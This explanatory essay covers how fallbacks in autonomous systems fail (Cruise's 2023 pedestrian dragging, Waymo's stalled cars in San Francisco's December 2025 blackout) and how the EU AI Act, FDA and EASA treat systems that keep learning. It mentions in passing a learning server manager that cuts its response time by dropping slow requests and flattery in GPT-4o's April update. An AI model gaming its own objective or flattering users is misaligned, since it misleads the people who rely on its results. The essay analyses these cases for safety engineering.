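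The car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped earlier because its left rear wheel was turning on the pedestrian's leg at a different speed from the other wheels. According to a passage of the Quinn Emanuel report quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), a diagnostic misidentified this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and triggered a stop. The X-15's yaw monitor had similarly misidentified a working gyroscope as faulty, but the car's error happened to help.

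Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The trigger misclassified the event, which better sensing could help prevent. But the fallback also moved the car too readily, since even a pedestrian who was hit by the side of a car may still be lying against it or partly underneath.

The car should move only if

qD < S

where q is the chance that someone is under or against the car, D is the harm done by moving onto that person, and S is the expected harm from waiting. Suppose waiting half a minute has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing another crash just as harmful as dragging someone. Moving is then justified only if q is below 1 in 10,000. Just after the car has hit something that might be a person, q is far higher than that. A rule that acts on the most likely explanation of an impact can therefore be wrong to move the car even if the explanation is usually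 right.

Koopman recommends that a driverless car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

### The recall and the decision to keep driving

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software. The company changed the part that detects collisions and chooses the response, and says the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. The report doesn't explain the new rule. If the update only improved the estimate of where an object hit the car, another wrong estimate could still make a car pull over. A rule that keeps the car still whenever the estimate is uncertain would protect against more cases.

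Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is about 40% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. One collision is too little evidence to determine the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

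The day after the collision, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the event an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided to keep the cars on the road. The rarity of an event is a poor reason to keep a fallback in service, because fallbacks are meant to handle rare and confusing situations.

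California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video on 3 October, over poor internet connections, but had not mentioned the dragging. On 26 October, Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed its investigation in January 2025 on the basis of the recall. Cruise had gone out of business by then and its software was no longer on public roads, so the new rule will not be tested over millions of miles of driving.

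### Dark traffic lights in December 2025

Waiting for remote assistance helps only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, an electrical substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that stalled driverless taxis blocked emergency crews and public transport in some places.

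According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up.

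Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told city supervisors that the cars had coped early in the outage. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the checks increasingly overloaded the remote staff towards evening. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

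Some of the stalled cars blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that staff may then have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently.

The city could not easily reach Waymo either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on the hotline as well as help for the cars.

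The number of stranded cars is uncertain, but Local News Matters puts it at over 1,500. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission at a January conference that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

### How a fleet uses up its helpers

A hypothetical fleet shows why remote confirmation can work in a small power cut but fail in a large one. Suppose each moving car reaches a dark traffic signal every 10 minutes and asks for confirmation at 80% of them, so each car makes 0.08 requests per minute. Thirty remote workers who take half a minute per check can answer 60 requests per minute.

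If the power cut affects 100 cars, they make about 8 requests per minute, and only about four cars are waiting at any moment. If it affects 1,000 cars, they would make 80 requests per minute, more than the staff can answer. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue grows until the cars still moving make exactly 60. The number of stopped cars is then

N − c/r

where N is the number of cars, c is the number of checks that staff can complete per minute, and r is the number of requests per minute from each moving car. Here that is 1,000 − 60/0.08 = 250. The table shows how the number changes:

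| Situation | Requests per minute if no car waits | Checks possible per minute | Cars stopped at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 cars affected | 8 | 60 | about 4 |
| 1,000 cars affected | 80 | 60 | 250 |
| 1,000 cars, and each check takes a full minute | 80 | 30 | 625 |
| 1,000 cars that ask half as often | 40 | 60 | about 20 |

In the third row, a car waits about 21 minutes for an answer. Blocked streets could easily make each check slower, which would make the congestion worse.

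Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because the cars had correctly identified the signals as dark, and asking for confirmation is reasonable for a single car. Engineers could have tested one car at thousands of dark junctions without discovering the problem.

The two incidents involve three kinds of failure, each with its own remedies:

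| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trigger misreads the event | Cruise's software recorded a side impact when the pedestrian was in front of the car | Better sensing, or the most cautious response whenever the evidence is unclear |
| The fallback suits a different event | Pulling over clears the road after a minor crash but drags a person who is under the car | A check for people around and under the car, and a wait for assistance before it moves |
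| Many units fall back at once | Waymo's cars overloaded the staff who confirm that a junction is safe | Fewer requests, reserve staff, and tests of the whole fleet |

All three can occur in a car that follows its rules exactly. Like a shield's guarantee, the rules are reliable only if their assumptions hold, and Waymo's rules assumed that someone would answer promptly.

### What Waymo changed

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for emergency workers.

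At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city supervisors asked whether Waymo was ready for another emergency. One objected to Waymo's dependence on remote workers in the Philippines. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" in the power cut and that Waymo could add remote assistance as demand rose, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. The city and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on police and firefighters to move its disabled cars.

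The explanation of the backlog comes mainly from Waymo, because neither this hearing nor the January conference was a technical investigation like Exponent's. It is plausible and fits what dispatchers experienced, but it doesn't include how many requests came in, how many people were available to answer them, or how long the cars waited.

Information about power cuts should reduce requests for human checks, which has a large effect in the hypothetical fleet, but it also means that more cars cross dark junctions without a person checking. Cruise may have made a similar trade-off before its collision. Koopman suspects that heavy criticism of cars stranded in traffic encouraged Cruise's engineers to have cars clear the road quickly. A company under pressure over stopped cars can end up with cars that move when they shouldn't, and pressure after a collision could lead to cars that stop when they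 should keep moving.

The change also covers only one cause of a surge. An earthquake could block streets and cut the mobile network at the same time, so that cars need help from remote staff but can't contact them. The cars would then need a fallback that works without that help, such as parking at the nearest clear kerb before the queue gets too long.

### Whether fallbacks prevent more harm than they cause

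A defender of these fallbacks can argue that the public mostly hears about the failures, because a car that pulls over safely after a minor collision isn't news. If 10,000 such manoeuvres prevent 50 serious injuries and cause one, abolishing them would do far more harm than good. During the power cut, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of junctions where the traffic lights were out, and some of the remote checks may have prevented crashes.

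This is a good argument for keeping fallbacks, but we can't tell from the published figures how large the benefit is. NHTSA examined 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five were collisions with pedestrians, and three of those caused injuries. Five collisions are too few to estimate how often pulling over does harm, and the reports don't count the crashes that pulling over prevented. The number of injuries is also unclear, because Quinn Emanuel describes the October collision as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles driven by Cruise's cars, whereas NHTSA counted three, perhaps over a different period or by a different definition.

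To measure the benefit, companies would have to record every fallback, including uneventful ones, along with the traffic, the car's response and any harm. Independent analysts could then replay the recorded scenes in simulation with a different response, such as staying put for 30 seconds instead of pulling over at once. Simulations depend on assumptions about how other drivers behave, so companies could check the results by randomly varying the waiting time after minor contacts with other vehicles, once remote staff have confirmed that nobody is near the car.

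Failures that affect many cars at once need separate figures. If 1,000 cars stall in the same power cut, that is evidence about one power cut, and their combined mileage is little help in predicting the next one. A company could instead simulate a blackout across its whole fleet, with realistic staffing and some calls left unanswered, and publish how many cars stop and for how long. It could also hold drills with the city's dispatchers to check whether they can reach someone while the cars are waiting.

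## What the EU AI Act and safety regulators require of systems that keep learning

Most public scrutiny of Cruise's and Waymo's fallbacks came after the fallbacks had failed on the road. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to plan for some failures before they sell an AI system. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the law permits learning in use. The strictest duties cover high-risk systems, mainly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or as safety components in regulated products.

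### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 sets the standard for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* uses "shall" for duties and "may" for options, and fail-safes are optional:

| Paragraph | Content | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15(1) | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with consistent performance throughout the system's life | Binding |
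| 15(3) | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Binding |
| 15(4) | As much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Binding |
| 15(4) | Redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans | Optional |
| 15(4) | For systems that keep learning, measures against feedback loops | Binding |
| 15(5) | Resilience to outsiders who try to alter the system, for instance by corrupting its training data | Binding |

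Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, the company that puts it on the market under its name, must make the system resilient but can choose how. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system detects certain anomalies or goes outside preset boundaries. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties. Article 14, however, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stop it in a safe state, where appropriate and proportionate. The Act thus comes closer to requiring a stop button than an automatic fail-safe.

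The clause on feedback loops concerns biased outputs that influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a city has two districts with equally many lifts, and 10% of the lifts in each are faulty. A learning system sends 80 of 100 inspections to the northern district because most old records came from there. Inspectors find 8 faults in the north and 2 in the south. If the system learns from these counts, it estimates that the north has four times as many faults and keeps sending 80 inspections there. Engineers can break the loop by comparing the share of inspections that find a fault, which is 10% in both districts, or by inspecting some lifts chosen at random.

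Many undesired optimisations don't need such a loop. For example, the server manager improves its mean response time the first time it drops a slow request. The general duty of resilience might cover such cases, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. If a provider measures performance by the learner's own objective, an undesired optimisation looks like an improvement. A regulator could object that the provider chose the wrong measure, but Article 15 doesn't specify which measure to use.

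### Changes planned in advance

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it is sold. This is a check against the Act's requirements, and providers can often carry it out themselves. The system needs another assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

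Under Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, changes from continued learning do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Without this exemption, a system that learned daily might need an assessment every day. Article 43(4) makes the exemption binding and requires the provider to describe the changes in the technical documentation.

It's unclear how precise that description must be. A provider could list ten permitted settings, define a range, or write that the system will improve with experience. The last would cover any change and make the condition meaningless. A range combined with tests seems the most sensible reading, but it would still allow some undesired optimisations. If the documentation allows the server manager to drop up to 5% of requests, dropping the 50 slowest in every 1,000 is a planned change, even though nobody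 meant the allowance to be used that way.

Monitoring after sale has to catch such cases. According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning, and providers should also report serious incidents. These include deaths and serious damage to health, property or the environment, so a provider could meet the reporting duty without reporting a harmful trend that had not yet caused one.

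Other companies can also change a system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, points out that repurposing can turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and that the intended purpose of agents is especially hard to determine. These rules work best when a person or company decides to make a change, but an agent that gradually adds memories and tools may move into a new use without anyone deciding that it should.

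### Later dates and many exceptions

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

Legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the new dates. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one developed at the Commission's request and published in the Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In the amendment, legislators urge the Commission to have such support ready in time, but the new dates apply even if it isn't. Without the standards, providers have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" robustness means, because Article 15 contains no numbers.

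Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether continued learning counts as a design change. The Act's original recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, but the test for a substantial modification refers to the initial conformity assessment, which many older systems never had under the Act.

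Article 15 would apply directly to few of the systems in the earlier cases. Cars and aircraft come under their own sector laws, and the amendment moved machinery under its sector law too. By August 2028, the Commission must update the machinery rules to reflect the Act's requirements. It must also take those requirements into account in aviation rules. General chatbots and coding agents are not usually high-risk.

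Google's cooling controller is harder to classify. Under the amendment, a system used only to optimise performance, and not for safety, is not a safety component. But a system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is one, whatever its purpose. A controller that saves energy in an office is probably exempt, while one that cools a dangerous chemical reaction is not. An undesired optimisation complicates this distinction, because a company could argue that its software had neither failed nor malfunctioned.

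### Medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should include a description of the specific changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes may be automatic or manual, and may apply to all devices or only some, such as those at one hospital.

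Suppose a program detects irregular heart rhythms. Its plan might allow retraining on new recordings from the same kind of sensor if the new version still detects at least 95% of the irregular rhythms in a separate test set. A version meant to diagnose a different disease needs a new submission, however well it scores. The plan is more specific than the AI Act's exemption because it must describe both the changes and the method for accepting them. Its weakness is that a version that raises far more false alarms can pass if the acceptance criteria don't cover them.

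In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance that covers only models that learn during development and are frozen at approval. It excludes learning in operation, so a manufacturer who wants an aircraft to learn in flight can't use the guidance to show that it is safe, although the exclusion is not a permanent ban.

### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, offer a more precise way to decide which changes are acceptable. They classify adaptations by their effect on the safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. In their example, a water heater's outflow must not stay above 90°C for more than two seconds. An ordinary feedback controller sets the heat, and the adaptation logic changes the controller's gains so that the water reaches a new target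 temperature within 60 seconds.

A Type 0 adaptation doesn't affect safety functions. In the heater, an independent monitor measures the outflow temperature and, if it exceeds 90°C, closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds. The safety case must show that the monitor is reliable and that no adaptation can interfere with it, after which the controller can adapt freely.

Type I adaptations do affect safety, but engineers have defined all the options in advance and shown that each is safe throughout the operating domain. The heater might choose among ten sets of gains that engineers have analysed and simulated. The options can also form a continuous range if the evidence covers all of it. (The X-15's range of gains would not have qualified, since its highest gains were safe only in thin air.)

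With Type II, engineers again define the options in advance, but some are safe only under certain conditions. The heater starts with a cautious setting. Once long-term measurements show that the incoming water is consistently fast-flowing and colder than 2°C, it switches to a more aggressive setting and adds these conditions to its safety case. The safety case must also show either that the heater can cope if the water turns warm or that such a change is sufficiently unlikely. The cautious setting is an obvious fallback because it's safe over a much wider range of conditions.

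In Type III, the system creates options that nobody defined beforehand. The heater now has a neural network as its controller, and the adaptation logic can change the network's weights and number of layers. It tests each new network in a set of simulations, installs the network only if it passes, and adds the results to the safety case. Since the simulations may miss something, the heater also tracks how long the outflow stays within 5% of the limit. If that time exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour, a fail-safe resets the controller. The self-modifying coding agents also belong to this type if their work affects safety.

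Diemert and Weber point out that whether a system uses learning doesn't determine its type of adaptation. A learner that only picks among ten safe settings makes Type I adaptations, so a bad choice affects the heater's performance but not its safety.

That conclusion depends on a complete list of hazards, and the heater's list contains only overheating. Suppose the learner is also rewarded for saving energy and picks a sluggish setting that leaves the tank lukewarm for days. Legionella bacteria, which can cause a fatal lung disease, grow well in lukewarm water. All ten settings passed the safety analysis, which did not cover bacterial growth.

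The taxonomy is also largely untested, as Diemert and Weber acknowledge, because the water heater is their only example. For a real heater they would probably recommend the simple independent monitor. They suggest that regulators could use the types as an additional measure of risk. The regulators discussed here don't use them, so the following comparison is an interpretation:

| Type | EU AI Act | FDA change plan | EASA's 2024 guidance |
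| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Only without learning in service |
| I | Acceptable if the assessment covers every option | Acceptable if the plan covers every option | Only without learning in service |
| II | Probably acceptable if the assessment also covers the conditions | Probably acceptable, for instance to suit one hospital | Only without learning in service |
| III | Doubtful, because nobody can list the changes in advance | Partly, if the plan fixes the retraining method and tests | Outside its scope |

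The FDA's approach comes closest to accepting Type III, because the agency approves the plan before anyone knows the retrained network's weights. But the manufacturer can test the new network before it reaches patients, whereas Diemert and Weber's heater tests and installs its own. EASA's guidance is stricter than the taxonomy in one respect, because it excludes even a learner that picks among ten proven settings.

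### What 3,000 successful trials show

Each of these approaches relies partly on tests. If a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, that supports a claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, says that current methods let critical subsystems achieve failure rates below one in a billion. To support that claim by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial per second.

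The bound also applies only to the version and conditions in the test:

| Evidence, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3,000 independent trials of the current version | 0.1% |
| 3,000 trials, but the system changed after the first 2,900 | 3% |
| 3,000 trials that only repeat 30 situations, with the same result each time | 9.5% |
| 3,000 independent trials, but 1% of real use takes place in untested conditions | 1.1% |

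The second row includes only the 100 trials of the new version. If the change was small, engineers may be able to argue that the older trials still count, but they have to base that argument on an analysis of the change. The last row shows the worst case, in which the system always fails in the untested conditions. Even this small gap in testing makes the bound eleven times as high.

Repeated updates make it more likely that some version will pass the test by chance. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, so if a learning system proposes 100 such versions and engineers test each one, about five will pass. A plan that allows many updates therefore needs a stricter test or a limit on the number of attempts.

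An independent monitor can reduce how much engineers have to prove about a learned controller. If the controller overheats the water once in 1,000 uses, and the monitor fails one time in a million when it is needed, they fail together about once in a billion uses. This assumes the failures are independent, which they would not be if the controller and the monitor shared a thermometer.

### Whether to freeze learning in critical uses

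Freezing a system before use keeps the tested version in service. Every unit runs the same model, so investigators can reproduce a failure and engineers can correct it everywhere. Freezing also prevents the system from learning new undesired optimisations after approval, but it would not remove those learned earlier, such as the flattery in GPT-4o's April update.

The main argument against freezing is that the world keeps changing. Diemert and Weber describe a delivery robot that has to recognise the edge of the pavement. If the city paints some edges red to mark no-stopping zones, a frozen robot may no longer detect them and could drive into traffic. In Gheibi and Weyns' simulated gas station, a classifier trained only once became unreliable as the sensors aged. The National Academies consider novelty inevitable in open environments, and write that a system would ideally detect it, respond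 safely and add it to the data for retraining.

Fixed safety limits can also become unsuitable when circumstances change. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, discusses a learning controller for jet engines. The engine should normally keep a margin of 6.6% from surge, an airflow disturbance that can destroy it. To avoid an imminent collision, a margin of 1% may be acceptable because it allows more thrust. A controller that always kept the 6.6% margin could protect the engine but leave the aircraft without enough thrust to avoid the collision.

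This example supports flexible limits more than unrestricted learning. Kurd and colleagues distinguish unexpected conditions from unknown ones. An overheated turbine blade is unexpected because the engine is regularly maintained, but engineers can still think of it beforehand and prepare a response. Their proposed framework goes further and calculates new limits in flight, which requires an accurate model of the engine. They warn that a sudden change of limits could disturb the controls.

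Engineers can also freeze the system in use, retrain a copy elsewhere and release it after testing. This leaves the question of how often to update. Suppose a frozen system causes extra failures at a rate of two per month after one month without an update, four per month after two, and so on. An update brings the rate back to zero but has a 5% chance of introducing a defect that causes 80 failures before engineers roll it back, or four on average. With T months between updates, the expected number of extra failures per month is

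T + 4/T

This is lowest at T = 2, with four extra failures per month. Yearly updates would cause about 12 and daily updates about 120.

Daily updates do badly in this calculation because it gives every update the same risk, whatever its size. If a daily update carried only a sixtieth of the risk of a two-monthly one, updating daily would be best. Supporters of continuous learning therefore need evidence that small changes are proportionally safer. The coding-agent experiments give some reason to doubt this, because small additions to memory caused large changes in behaviour. In safety-critical uses, it seems wise to freeze anything the safety case depends on between tested releases, and to allow learning in service only where it can't affect safety or where engineers have shown every option to be safe.

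The AI Act's exemption for older systems may encourage companies to freeze systems just to avoid regulation. A company can keep selling an old design to private customers without meeting Article 15 as long as it leaves the design unchanged. If it redesigns the system to cope with new conditions, it may have to pass a full assessment. The assessment is reasonable, but its cost could keep an outdated system in use even after its maker knows how to improve it.
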